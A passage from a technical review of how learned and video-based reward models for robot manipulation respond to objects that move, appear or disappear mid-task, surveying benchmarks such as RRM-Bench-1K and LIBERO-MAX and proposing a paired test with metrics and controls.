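A robot could query the language model whenever it detects an unfamiliar object. That would catch the phone but miss a change in a known object, such as a mug that is now empty. The robot also has to decide what to do while it waits for the answer.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MotorMind*, measured how accurately and quickly language models answered questions about a robot's next action, its progress and whether a step was complete. GPT-6 Astra answered 73 per cent correctly and took 8.7 seconds per question on average. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next answered 52 per cent correctly and took 0.28 seconds. These questions weren't about which objects matter, but the response times show how far an object could move before a model answers. A mug moving at 20 cm per second would travel about 6 cm in 0.28 seconds. In 8.7 seconds it would travel 1.7 m, further than the inner path across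 the table. To use the slower model, the robot would have to stop, or treat every unfamiliar object as a laptop until it had an answer.

MotorMind, a system in which a language model chooses the robot's actions, includes a monitor that could help with this. A language model checks new images in the background and can stop the robot at the end of its current action if the scene has changed. The system then discards the remaining actions and chooses new ones. It also ignores answers about attempts that have already ended. A mug robot would similarly need to ignore answers about phones that somebody has since removed. On a real arm, MotorMind averaged 95 per cent success across ordinary tasks and ones that a person disturbed, but this result is evidence about a policy rather than a learned reward.

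### Two objects in one role

GIFT's prompt lets several new objects take the role of the same training object. If the reward accepts only one laptop, it can't take both a laptop and a phone in that role, just as it couldn't take two laptops. The mapping doesn't specify how to combine them, so the designer still has to choose a rule, such as summing over every object in the role.

The shared role may also be too coarse. A person might want 50 cm between the coffee and a laptop but accept 20 cm for a cheap calculator. Water can damage both objects, but giving them the same penalty would send the robot on unnecessary detours.

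### When the model is unsure

A language model's answer is most useful if it comes with a reliable confidence estimate. Suppose the robot can carry the mug straight over an unfamiliar object or take a detour with a penalty of 0.2. Going straight has a penalty of 1 if the object matters and none if it doesn't. The robot can also ask the person, with a penalty of 0.1, and then choose correctly. If p is the probability that the object matters, the expected penalties are p for going straight, 0.2 for the detour and 0.1 + 0.2p for asking.

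| Probability that the object matters | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | Go straight |
| Between 0.125 and 0.5 | Ask the person |
| Above 0.5 | Take the detour |

A label such as "laptop" or "distractor" doesn't give the robot this probability. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT doesn't calibrate its confidence or abstain when uncertain. Hwang and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates to their masks. ALGAE prompts the language model for a confidence between 0 and 1, but the published procedure doesn't use the number.

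GIFT's experiments suggest a starting point for deciding when a robot should ask a person about an object. Amin and colleagues repeated each mapping ten times and kept the most common answer. If the language model matched the phone to the laptop seven times and called it a distractor three times, the robot could treat the disagreement as a reason to ask. A drop in situational confidence after the phone appeared would be another reason, if the robot was watching a person at the time. But a language model can give the same wrong answer ten times, so designers would first have to measure how often it is right at each level of agreement, using objects that people have already judged.

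## Do reward models that judge video respond to scene changes?

A video reward model takes camera images and an instruction such as "hand the mug to the person", and outputs a score for how far the task has advanced or whether it has succeeded. Developers usually build one on a vision-language model. A phone that appears mid-task is part of the reward model's input as soon as it enters the camera's view, because the model has no predefined features, object slots or list of objects.

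But even when the phone is in the image, the score may not depend on it in the right way. A reward formula that includes the mug's current distance to the laptop has to change when the laptop moves, whereas a video reward model has to learn from examples which changes in an image matter. The model also usually scores task completion, which is narrower than what a person wants. If the instruction only mentions handing over the mug, carrying coffee above the laptop completes the task as well as going around it.

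According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a progress score should distinguish actions that advance the task from those that change nothing and those that undo earlier work. Successful demonstrations contain few actions that undo earlier work, so it is hard for a model to learn to recognize them.

### Why a model can learn the clock

Robometer, a reward model that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe in *ROBOMETER*, gets its basic training labels from elapsed time. In a successful demonstration with T frames, frame t has the label

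pₜ = t / T

Each frame is labeled by its position in the video, with 0.5 for the middle frame and 1 for the last, so nobody has to annotate the frames by hand. The labels are roughly right as long as the demonstrator works steadily. But a model could fit them perfectly by outputting each frame's position without using the images.

Developers try to keep reward models from relying on elapsed time. Robometer's training clips start and end at random points and always have eight frames, so a clip's length doesn't indicate its quality. ReWiND, the earlier reward in the box-opening experiments, marks only the first frame's position in the sequence. Neither measure adds examples of a robot losing progress it had made.

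The mistake is harmful when the score is used to train a policy. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds the change in estimated progress to the task's own reward, as FLORA does. Ignoring discounting, if the estimate drifts from 0.50 to 0.55 while the mug slips out of the gripper, the robot gets a bonus of 0.05 for dropping it. If the estimate fell to 0.20, the robot would instead get a penalty of 0.30.

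An easy way to create examples of lost progress, used by both ReWiND and Robometer, is to play part of a demonstration backwards and give it falling progress labels. Nie and colleagues point out that reversing frames can't produce failure states that the original video never contained. For example, a reversed handover shows the gripper taking the mug back, but not a dropped mug tipping over and spilling.

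### A benchmark in which credit can fall

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark that tests whether reward scores follow the state of the task. The benchmark has 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies on 52 tasks, with up to three cameras per execution. The researchers tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers.

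For each task, the researchers wrote down the conditions that earn credit. Annotators then marked when each condition was met and when it was lost, and a program used these marks to calculate the correct score over time. In one video, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocks the shelf over at 19.6 seconds, and the correct score drops to zero. Counting only completed actions would have given a final score of 0.25.

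The benchmark includes four contrast suites, each designed to separate the state of the task from something that usually accompanies success.

| Suite | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | The robot makes a wiping motion but the stain remains | Score it below an execution that removes the stain |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Score it below a correct placement |
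| Persistence/Reversal | The robot knocks over the shelf it has filled | Lower the score when the shelf falls |
| Visibility | The wrist camera can't see inside the drawer | Abstain or become less certain |

The main test compares frames one second apart and checks whether each evaluator's score moves in the right direction. The correct score changed in 17,381 of these pairs and fell in 1,702 of those, about one in ten. The table shows selected single-camera results. Recall is the share of real falls in score that the evaluator detected, precision is the share of its predicted falls that were real, and F1 combines the two. The last column is the usual order metric, which measures how consistently scores rise over time in successful videos.

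| Evaluator | Recall of falls | Precision of falls | F1 for falls | Order metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.807 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.832 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.915 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.695 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown two frames at a time | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.34 | None |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole sequence | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.898 |
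| Elapsed time only | 0 | None | 0 | 1.000 |

GPT-6.1 Sol had the best F1 for falls, but it missed about three quarters of them when it saw the whole sequence. When it saw two frames at a time, it caught more falls but raised more false alarms. RoboReward gives whole-number grades from 1 to 5, which are too coarse to register most changes. Many other specialised models instead predicted falls in steps where the task was advancing. The median one did so in a quarter of those steps.

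These are direct tests of the reward, with no policy trained on the scores.

### Drops, lost achievements and wrong destinations

Evaluators responded differently to different causes of a fall. To measure this, Liang, Lin and colleagues compared each evaluator's recall for a given cause with how often it predicted a fall overall. An evaluator that predicted falls at random would have the same figure for both.

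Every general-purpose model detected the 704 falls caused by drops and failed releases at a rate 10 to 36 percentage points above its overall detection rate. A model can recognize a falling object as a setback even when it hasn't interpreted the instruction correctly.

Another 66 falls followed the loss of something the robot had already achieved, like the books on the shelf. Robometer detected 55 per cent of them, 40 points above its overall rate, and one version of Robo-Dopamine, a model that compares pairs of images, detected 68 per cent. VLAC-Cut had the best F1 for falls among the specialised models with one camera, but it detected only 15 per cent of these 66. RoboReward detected none. All 66 falls came from seven executions, so these percentages could change a lot with more recordings.

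The 54 falls after a placement at the wrong destination were harder to detect. The general-purpose models detected between 4 and 35 per cent of them when given two frames at a time, and at most 6 per cent when given the sequence. No specialised model detected more than half. The robot's motion in these videos looks successful, so a model can find the error only by checking the video against the instruction.

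The same weakness would matter in the mug task if the robot is told to hand over the coffee without passing above any electronics, and a phone then appears on its route. As the arm carries the mug over the phone, nothing falls and the mug keeps getting closer to the person. A model that tracks apparent progress would keep raising its score even though the robot is breaking the instruction.

### When the camera can't see

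Some videos in the benchmark hide the decisive part of the scene. The researchers compared 26 evaluators on these videos and on clear views of the same executions. The average of the F1 scores for rises and falls was lower without the clear view for 24 evaluators, and at least 0.04 lower for 15 of them. In one successful execution, the robot put a bottle opener in a drawer and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which didn't show the placement.

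Twenty-two videos showed no evidence of the task. Given two frames at a time from these videos, six of the seven general-purpose models reported progress in 55 to 99 per cent of the steps. The prompt partly explains this, because it allowed only "closer" or "further" as an answer. When the same models were given the whole sequence and could assign equal scores, their scores stayed almost constant. None of the 27 evaluators had a way to report that a video showed too little to judge.

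Five models that take each camera view as a separate input did better with a poor main view and two other cameras than with one clear view. A second camera could therefore help a video reward when the robot's arm hides the laptop. With one camera, the score alone wouldn't show whether the laptop was safe or just hidden.

### Why elapsed time gets a perfect score

The order metric in the table, value-order correlation, is the correlation between an evaluator's scores and elapsed time, averaged over successful videos. The control in the last row outputs elapsed time as its score, so its correlation is exactly 1.

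A correct evaluator can score lower on this metric than a clock, which only tracks elapsed time. For example, in a successful five-frame video where the robot drops the mug and picks it up again, the correct progress scores might be 0, 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 1. These scores have a correlation of 0.82 with time, compared with 1.00 for the clock.

The trained models also tend to follow elapsed time. On executions that included a setback or ended unfinished, 17 of the 27 evaluators followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task in most cases. Robometer did so in 75 per cent of cases.

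Although RoboReward was weak at detecting falls, it was good at judging finished executions. Of the tenth that it scored highest, 93 per cent were fully complete, compared with 47 per cent of a random selection. Such a model can pick good recordings for a training set, but it would be a poor choice for alerting a robot during a task that somebody has just undone its work.

### Changes that come from outside

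About 92 per cent of the setbacks in RRM-Bench-1K either ended a failed attempt or followed a dropped object or failed release. Most were therefore the robot's own failures, so the benchmark tests how reward models respond to lost progress much more than how they respond to outside changes.

A robot's own mistake can look very different from an outside change. The mistake usually happens near the robot's gripper and interrupts its motion. When a person slides a laptop into the mug's path, the arm may keep moving smoothly while the change happens in another part of the image. An outside change can also leave the completed work intact and only lengthen the rest of the task, or it can help, as when the person reaches out to take the mug early.

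Direct evidence about outside changes is mostly illustrated examples. In *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a person moves the target slot while a robot is trying to insert a part. The robot misses, and the estimated progress drops sharply. In *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026), a hand shifts the target board, and the estimated progress also drops, then recovers as the robot realigns. In both cases, the reported drop comes when the robot misses the new position, so the models may have responded to the misalignment rather than to the move that caused it.

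*PALM* (2026) reports an example with the opposite result. Somebody moved a grape twice while a robot was trying to pick it up. The progress estimate wobbled each time and then returned to its earlier upward trend, which the paper presents as robustness. That is reasonable if the grape stayed about as easy to reach. If it moved further away, the robot had more left to do, and a correct estimate should have stayed lower for a while. A model whose estimate partly tracked elapsed time would also soon return to its old trend. To distinguish this from robustness, researchers would have to vary how far the grape moves and check whether the size of the drop varies with it. Existing benchmarks with deliberate mid-task events, such as LIBERO-MAX, score policies and not rewards.

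### Memory and more than one hypothesis

A single image often doesn't show how far a task has advanced. A robot holding a bottle above a basket may be about to put it in or may have just taken it out. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with REMORA, a progress model that carries information forward from earlier frames.

For each camera, REMORA keeps eight lists of numbers as its memory M. At every new frame, it computes a candidate memory C from the old memory and the new image. Apart from a normalising step, the update is

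Mₜ = (1 − G)Mₜ₋₁ + G·C

where a trained network chooses each weight in G between 0 and 1. A low weight preserves what the model stored earlier, and a high weight replaces it.

REMORA then assigns a probability to each of 201 levels of progress. If the image could belong to an early or a late stage, the distribution may have one peak at 0.3 and another at 0.7. REMORA picks the peak closest to its previous estimate rather than the average of 0.5, which matches neither stage. If the previous estimate was 0.68, it picks 0.7. If a drop then removes the upper peak, the estimate can fall to 0.3.

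This rule keeps the estimate steady, but it could delay the response to an outside change. If somebody takes a bottle back out of the basket while the robot's arm partly blocks the view, the distribution may still have a small peak at 0.7 and a larger one at 0.3. REMORA would stay at 0.7 as long as the smaller peak counted as a candidate.

To train the model, Wang and colleagues recorded ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 episodes in which a robot handles parcels or scans and stores medicine bottles. They labelled the stages of each task and the frames containing errors, such as empty grasps and drops. During an error, the target progress falls in each frame by

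min(α, v / L)

where α is the rate at which progress was rising before the error, v is the progress when the error began and L is the error's length in frames. For example, if progress was rising by 0.01 per frame and had reached 0.40, a 20-frame error lowers the target to 0.20. The target then climbs again, at whatever rate reaches the end of the stage on time.

These labels deduct more the longer an error lasts. A bottle that falls to the floor in five frames would lower the label by 0.05, although the robot may have to start the whole grasp again. *Grana* (2026) uses a different rule, which it illustrates with a robot that loses a screw in a nine-step task. The robot keeps its credit for the six steps it has completed, but gets none for inserting the screw until it begins to recover the screw. Before then, it carries a drill to the empty hole and puts the drill back, and the target doesn't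 rise. That rule would also suit a task in which somebody takes away the robot's mug, since moving the empty gripper towards the person shouldn't count as progress.

The next table compares REMORA with SARM, an earlier model that also divides tasks into stages. The researchers trained both on the same targets. The error is the average distance between a model's predictions and the targets on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rank correlation measures how well the model orders an episode's frames by progress.

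| Model | Parcels, error | Parcels, rank correlation | Bottles, error | Bottles, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.033 | 0.959 |
| REMORA, using the median instead of the nearest peak | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.060 | 0.870 |
| SARM | 0.018 | 0.988 | 0.035 | 0.978 |

Choosing the nearest peak helped a lot with the bottles, where 25 of the 120 test episodes contained mistakes, but made little difference with the parcels, where only one of 196 did. REMORA's estimates were much smoother than SARM's, though SARM ordered the bottle frames better.

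These figures measure the quality of the progress estimate directly, without a policy. But they average over whole episodes, and error frames make up only about 3 per cent of the labelled bottle data, so a model could track setbacks poorly and still have a low average error. Every episode in ReSTEP also ends in success, so a model trained on it is given no examples of setbacks that the robot fails to repair, such as a person permanently taking the bottle away.

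### Training a policy against a frozen reward

Training a policy on a faulty score can make the fault more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained its policy on scores from a frozen copy of Robometer. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2 per cent of attempts and the upper one in 14.1 per cent. For comparison, the researchers also trained policies on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. They then ran some of the policies on a real robot, with 120 trials for each row of results.

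| Reward used in training | Change in success, simulation | Change in wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points | Not tested | Not tested |
| Simulator's completion record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | 20.0% | 10.0% |
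| Robometer on corrected video | +14.1 points | +1.9 points | 18.3% | 10.8% |

With Robometer, the success rate and wrong-drawer failures both rose, so the success rate alone would have made the training look effective. These results are about policies, but the comparison with the completion record isolates the reward as the cause.

The explanation uses a standard result about training that keeps a new policy close to the old one. If π₀ is the old policy's distribution over trajectories, the best new distribution is

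π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ)·exp(R(τ)/β)

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average over all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most attempts achieved little. If every attempt had the average score for its type and β were 1, success would rise from 17 to 23 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 18 per cent. Robometer didn't have to prefer the wrong drawer. It only had to score the wrong drawer well above the robot's ordinary failures.

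In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube and ignore a similar one. Robometer scored stacks higher when they used the cube in one of two positions, whichever cube that was. When the wrong cube was in that position, training on this reward raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent. When the cubes were swapped, training on the same reward eliminated wrong stacks. The swap happened at reset, not during the task, but it shows that a video reward can pass a check in one layout and fail when the objects are rearranged.

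Luo and colleagues also corrected the reward. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the video again and scored it with Robometer. The upper drawer, which starts partly open, then appeared no further open than at the start. On the starting policy's attempts, this cut the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 over all attempts. The correction prevented almost all of the increase in wrong-drawer failures (last row of the table).

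The correction assumes that only the robot moves things. If someone slides a laptop into the mug's path and the instruction names only the mug and the person, the new video would show the laptop back where it started. The reward would then score the robot's path against a scene that no longer exists. To avoid this, the simulator would have to undo only the movements the robot caused.

### Describing the scene before scoring it

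General-purpose models often assume that a robot is succeeding at the task in the instruction. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.3, asked to score a video of a robot "unfolding" a shirt, wrote code that rewarded movement between frames. The robot was in fact folding the shirt. In *D&A*, short for Describe & Assess, they try to prevent this by splitting the work into stages:

1. One query lists the objects in the scene, using the instruction and the video.
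2. A second query describes each frame in terms of those objects, without seeing the instruction.
3. A third query gets the instruction and the descriptions but no images. It states what the finished task would look like and scores each frame against that.

The third prompt has explicit rules for absent objects. If all the required objects are absent, the score is zero throughout. If some are present, the robot can earn partial credit. The model may not substitute a different object just because it could play the same role. The prompt also allows progress to go down.

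These rules work well for an object that was never there, but they are less clear about one that disappears. If somebody takes the mug away halfway through, the early descriptions still mention it, so the rule for absent objects doesn't apply. To lower the score, the model has to rely on the general rule that progress can fall. The rules are also unclear about objects the robot should avoid. For the instruction "hand over the mug without passing above the laptop", a model could count the laptop as a required object and lower the score when its owner takes it away, even though the task is easier without it.

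D&A with Gemini 3 Flash ranked successful and failed attempts better than Robometer on the researchers' own benchmark. Its rank agreement was 0.67, compared with 0.56 for Robometer, where 1 is perfect. D&A reached 0.79 with GPT-6 Astra. Describing the video without the instruction helped only when the model first listed the objects. In one comparison, leaving out the list reduced the agreement from 0.63 to 0.46 because the descriptions missed objects that mattered.

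A real robot kept putting an ice cream cone in a bowl instead of fruit. Training with D&A's scores raised its success rate from 10 to 100 per cent in about 90 minutes. This result measures the robot's policy, and the ranking tests compare final scores, so neither shows how quickly the score responds when an object moves or disappears.

D&A would also be slow to use during a task. It scores a finished video, and its average time per video ranged from 24 to 58 seconds across four Gemini models. It usually describes only a few frames and fills in the scores between them, so it could miss a laptop that was on the table briefly. Memmel and colleagues also note that text is a poor way to express exact distances, which is a problem for a person who wants half a metre between the coffee and the laptop.

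### Does training on failures help?

There is a strong case for training on failed executions when the goal is to tell good attempts from bad ones. Robometer pairs a failed video with a successful one for the same instruction and learns that the successful one is better, so nobody has to label how much progress the failed attempt made at each moment. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained three versions and tested them on robots and scenes outside the training data.

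| Training | Order metric | Rank agreement | Average score gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Time labels and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, with failed executions added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Adding comparisons and failures doubled the rank agreement but barely changed the order metric. In one example, the full model's estimate fell sharply when the robot dropped a marker, while RoboReward's stayed high.

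Yet on RRM-Bench-1K, the same model predicted progress in 74 per cent of the steps where the task state got worse. This is probably because comparing whole videos doesn't show when something went wrong, as a failed attempt may include useful work and a successful one may include a drop and a recovery.

Nie and colleagues supply the missing timing. From about 100,000 recordings of real robots, they selected and marked executions in which progress stalled, fell or recovered. If a cup falls and the robot picks it up again, the frames after the drop must score lower than the frames before it and after the recovery. The penalty for a frame during the loss is

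max(0, pₜ − min(p_before, p_after) + m)²

where pₜ is the model's score for that frame and m is the required gap. With scores of 0.6 before the drop and 0.7 after the recovery, and a gap of 0.1, a frame that scores 0.65 has a penalty of 0.0225, and one that scores 0.5 or less has none. The annotators only have to agree that the cup's fall was a loss, not on its size.

After 30 minutes of training on real robots, policies using the resulting reward succeeded in 60.0 per cent of attempts at precise insertion, compared with 37.8 per cent for policies using Robometer. On easier tasks, the success rates were 90.0 and 81.7 per cent. These gains support using more detailed labels, but they measure the reward only indirectly, through the policy's success. Event2Reward was not among the 27 evaluators in RRM-Bench-1K, so its recall for different kinds of loss is unknown.

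VLAC-Cut's results suggest that such labels may not be enough. Its developers trained it on recordings with failures, setbacks and recoveries, and labelled progress as positive or negative. It detected falls better than any other specialised model with one camera, but still missed 85 per cent of the lost achievements. It also gave half of the failed executions in the first two suites a final score typical of success.

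A reward model can learn to recognize a robot's mistakes without learning to recognize whether the task's conditions still hold. If a person lifts an item the robot has already placed off a shelf, the video shows no robot mistake and looks much like a successful pick-up. To learn that this undoes progress, the model needs examples of people reversing the robot's work. It also needs examples of people moving irrelevant objects, so that it doesn't treat every human action as lost progress.

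## How should a learned reward be tested under mid-task change?

Researchers have mostly tested learned rewards by rearranging objects between tasks. The best-controlled design for testing changes during a task is LIBERO-MAX, a September 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues with 8,000 pairs of simulated runs. It tests policies, but much of its design would also suit a test of rewards.

### Two runs with the same history

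Both runs in a pair start from the same state, with the same instruction and random seed. In the first run, the policy works undisturbed while the simulator records its actions. In the second, the simulator replays those actions until the robot's hand comes close to a chosen object, then changes the scene once and lets the policy continue. The difference in success rates therefore measures the effect of the change.

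The table breaks down the overall losses of 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points by event. The medians are calculated from the results for the fourteen policies, and negative values indicate gains.

| Event | Median loss, points | Range across policies |
|---|---|---|
| Target object moves | 40.7 | 23.9 to 52.5 |
| Camera shifts | 29.4 | −0.9 to 55.9 |
| Camera images become noisy | 27.0 | 17.3 to 67.9 |
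| Destination moves | 24.8 | 13.8 to 52.4 |
| Five irrelevant objects appear | 12.7 | 3.5 to 26.3 |
| Obstacle appears | 4.4 | 1.8 to 8.3 |
| Colours change | 2.6 | 0.0 to 24.4 |
| Lighting changes | 0.6 | −0.7 to 7.6 |

Relocation and changes to the camera or sensor hurt performance the most. The obstacle seems to have hurt it less than five irrelevant objects did, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure contacts or other safety outcomes. A robot that knocked the obstacle over and still finished the task would count as a success. Similarly, a benchmark that only checks whether the mug arrives would not detect that the robot had carried coffee over a phone.

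The averages also combine successes lost with successes gained. MolmoAct2, the policy with the highest success rate after the event, had these results:

| | Succeeded with the event | Failed with the event |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded undisturbed | 5,091 | 1,336 |
| Failed undisturbed | 264 | 1,309 |

MolmoAct2's net loss is (1,336 − 264) / 8,000, or 13.4 points. But it succeeded in 6,427 undisturbed runs, and the event turned 1,336 of those, or 20.8 per cent, into failures. SmolVLA had the smallest net loss, 11.0 points, because it succeeded in only 26.1 per cent of undisturbed runs, but it lost 56.1 per cent of those successes.

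For camera shifts, the researchers also ran three policies with the new view in place from reset. X-VLA succeeded in 68.2 per cent of undisturbed runs, 12.4 per cent with a mid-task shift and 1.3 per cent with the shift at reset. The new view was therefore hard for X-VLA at either time, and progress made before a mid-task shift helped. Comparing the two timings case by case also revealed failures that the averages hid. Across the three policies, 84 runs failed with a mid-task shift although the same policy had succeeded both undisturbed and with the shift at reset.

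LIBERO-MAX has only one event per run, always before the robot grasps anything. Automated checks screened the changed scenes, but people haven't finished checking that every task remains possible.

### Drops and repeated moves

Two other benchmarks cover later parts of a task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReViP*, study false completion, in which a policy stops as if it had finished although the cameras show that it hasn't. Their suite has eight simulated tasks: five in which the robot drops the object, two in which the target is swapped with a similar object, and one in which both the target and its destination are moved. The policy π0 succeeded in 36 per cent of attempts. ReViP, which adds a vision-language model's description of the task's current stage to π0, succeeded in 59 per cent, or 62 per cent with a larger model.

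An experiment on a real robot tested why π0 continues a task without the object. The researchers closed the gripper too early, so the robot's own sensors indicated that it was holding a cup while the cameras showed that it wasn't. In 46 of 50 trials, the robot continued to the destination without the cup. When the researchers blanked out the sensor readings, that number fell to 17, but success on the ordinary task fell from 70 to 40 per cent. The policy had relied too heavily on these readings, but it also needed them for the ordinary task.

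In MotorMind's ten scene-shift tasks, the target moves before the robot grasps it, or the destination moves while the robot is carrying something, with up to three moves per task. MotorMind succeeded in 90 per cent of these tasks, and the best alternative in 70 per cent. Li and colleagues describe the tasks as stress tests rather than precise measurements. The second and third moves happen only if the robot gets far enough, so a method that fails early faces fewer of them. On a real arm, MotorMind's successes fell only from 59 to 55 out of 60 trials when a person moved or replaced an object.

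### Why success rates can't locate a fault in a reward

All three benchmarks measure whether a policy completes the task. Researchers could train a policy on a learned reward and test it on any of them, but a failure wouldn't show whether the reward or another part of the system caused it.

Two follow-up experiments in LIBERO-MAX show how much the other parts matter, because they changed the success rate of the X-VLA policy without changing what it had learned. Repairing noisy camera images before X-VLA received them raised its success rate after the noise began from 40.7 to 47.7 per cent. Changing how many actions X-VLA took between camera images changed its success rate after events from 10.8 to 39.2 per cent.

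A policy can also succeed when its learned reward is wrong. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give an example in which a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The robot reaches A and appears to have the right reward. If A later becomes unreachable, the robot goes to C, the person's last choice. An object that arrives mid-task and blocks the best path could expose this kind of error.

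### A paired test for rewards

The test proposed here is a synthesis of published designs, not an existing benchmark. It takes the shared history from LIBERO-MAX and applies it to a reward's scores. It crosses three kinds of change with two kinds of object:

| Change | Relevant object | Irrelevant object |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | Laptop slides towards the mug's path | Pencil slides towards the path |
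| Appears | Somebody puts down a phone | Somebody puts down a coaster |
| Disappears | The owner takes the laptop | Somebody takes the pencil |

A simulator can run each case in four steps.

1. Give a simulated person a ground-truth reward that covers every object in the test, including those that arrive later. Use the same reward for the original and the changed scene.
2. Move the mug along a fixed path to a chosen point, then save the complete state of the simulation.
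3. Make two copies. Leave one alone and change one object in the other.
4. Generate a set of arm motions from that point to the person's hand. Score every motion in both scenes, with both the learned reward and the ground-truth reward.

Thirty motions give 435 pairs to compare in each scene. The path before the event is fixed, so every reward is tested in the same situation. In LIBERO-MAX, by contrast, each policy produced its own history, and 3 to 12 per cent of episodes never reached the event.

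Which objects are relevant depends on the person, so the same physical event can be used in both columns. If a laptop slides across the table in the same way for one person who minds it and one who doesn't, the camera images are identical, so a reward that responds correctly in both cases can't be reacting only to the sight of something moving.

The test should include some relevant changes that reverse which path is best and others that leave it the same. Otherwise a reward could pass by always changing its ranking of the paths when something moves, or by never changing it.

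### What to measure

The basic measurement is the pairwise win rate in each scene, leaving out pairs that the ground truth scores equally. A high win rate after the event can be misleading if the event changes few preferences. Suppose the win rate was w before the event, and the event reverses the true order of a fraction f of the pairs. If the learned reward doesn't respond at all, and its errors are spread evenly, its new win rate is

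(1 − f)·w + f·(1 − w)

If a learned reward has a win rate of 0.95 before an event, and the event reverses the correct order of 10% of the pairs, a reward that missed the event completely would still have an overall win rate of 0.86, only slightly worse than before. Researchers should therefore also report the win rate for the reversed pairs alone, where the same reward would score 0.05.

Regret after replanning measures the practical cost. A planner finds the motion with the highest learned reward in the changed scene, starting from the mug's current position. Its regret is

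[R*(best) − R*(chosen)] / [R*(best) − R*(worst)]

where R* is the ground-truth reward. Zero means that the robot chose the best available motion, and one means that it chose the worst.

The remaining measurements follow a single motion across the two scenes. Let Δ* be the change in its ground-truth score and Δ the change in its learned score, after rescaling the learned scores to match the ground truth in the original scene. An adjustment that is equal for every motion doesn't affect the choice between them, so subtract the average over all motions from both Δ and Δ*. When the object is irrelevant, Δ* is zero, and any remaining Δ is an error. When the object is relevant, the size of the learned response is

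Σ Δ·Δ* / Σ (Δ*)²

summed over the motions. A value of 1 means that the learned scores change by the right amount on average, 0 means no response, and a negative value means that they change in the wrong direction.

This can reveal a fault before it causes a bad choice. In the earlier example, the inner path scored −0.1 and the outer path −0.4 with the laptop at (0, 0.7). Moving the laptop to (0, 0.2) changes the correct scores to −0.4 and 0. A learned reward whose scores change by only half the correct amount gives −0.25 and −0.2, so the robot still chooses the outer path, with zero regret. But if the laptop slides only 18 cm, to (0, 0.52), the correct scores are −0.28 and −0.22, while the learned reward gives −0.19 and −0.31, so the robot wrongly takes the inner path.

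These measurements differ in how strictly they test a reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders similar measures from weak to strong. The weakest requires only that the learned reward lead to the best action, and the strongest requires that it match the full reward. By this ordering, regret is a weak test, the win rate is a stronger one, and the change in score is the strictest. A reward used only to choose a robot's path may not need to pass the change-in-score test, but a reward whose scores are used to train a policy might.

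### Controls

Three controls extend the earlier check of a single run's log to a whole set of scenes.

- **True positions.** Give the learned reward the simulator's object positions in place of the camera's estimates. If the win rate recovers, perception was at fault. A reward that reads images can't take positions, so the closest equivalent is a clear, noise-free view.
- **True reward.** Give the same planner the ground-truth reward and the simulator's positions, with the same time limit. Any regret that remains comes from the planner.
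- **Change at reset.** Start a new episode with the mug already at the chosen point and the objects in their changed positions. If the reward does well here but badly after a mid-task change, it's using outdated information from before the event.

The reset control matters because many learned rewards have no memory. A reward that scores each state from the objects' current positions must give the same score whether the laptop arrived a second ago or an hour ago. The two scores can differ only if the reward uses information from earlier in the task, such as a position saved at the start, the points FLORA chose in the first image, or a video reward model's earlier frames. LIBERO-MAX's reset runs also restarted the robot's motion, so the robot visited different positions and had more of the task left to do. Testing a reward doesn't require restarting the motion, because the test can place the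 mug anywhere.

Tests of video reward models need one more control, in which a hand reaches onto the table and leaves without moving anything. If the progress score drops, the model is responding to the hand. RRM-Bench-1K has too few outside changes for this test.

If a language model writes or revises the reward during the task, the simulation should keep running while the robot waits for the model. MotorMind's tests do this, advancing the simulation by one step for every 0.05 seconds of waiting. If the scene were paused instead, the test would miss failures caused by correct answers that come too late.

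### Diagnosing an invented result

The numbers below are invented. They describe one learned reward under four of the six kinds of change. Its win rate was 0.95 before every event. The planner had a regret of 0.01 with the true reward, so it did not cause the poor results.

| Mid-task change | Pairs whose true order reverses | Win rate after | With true positions | Same change at reset | Regret |
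|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop moves | 40% | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
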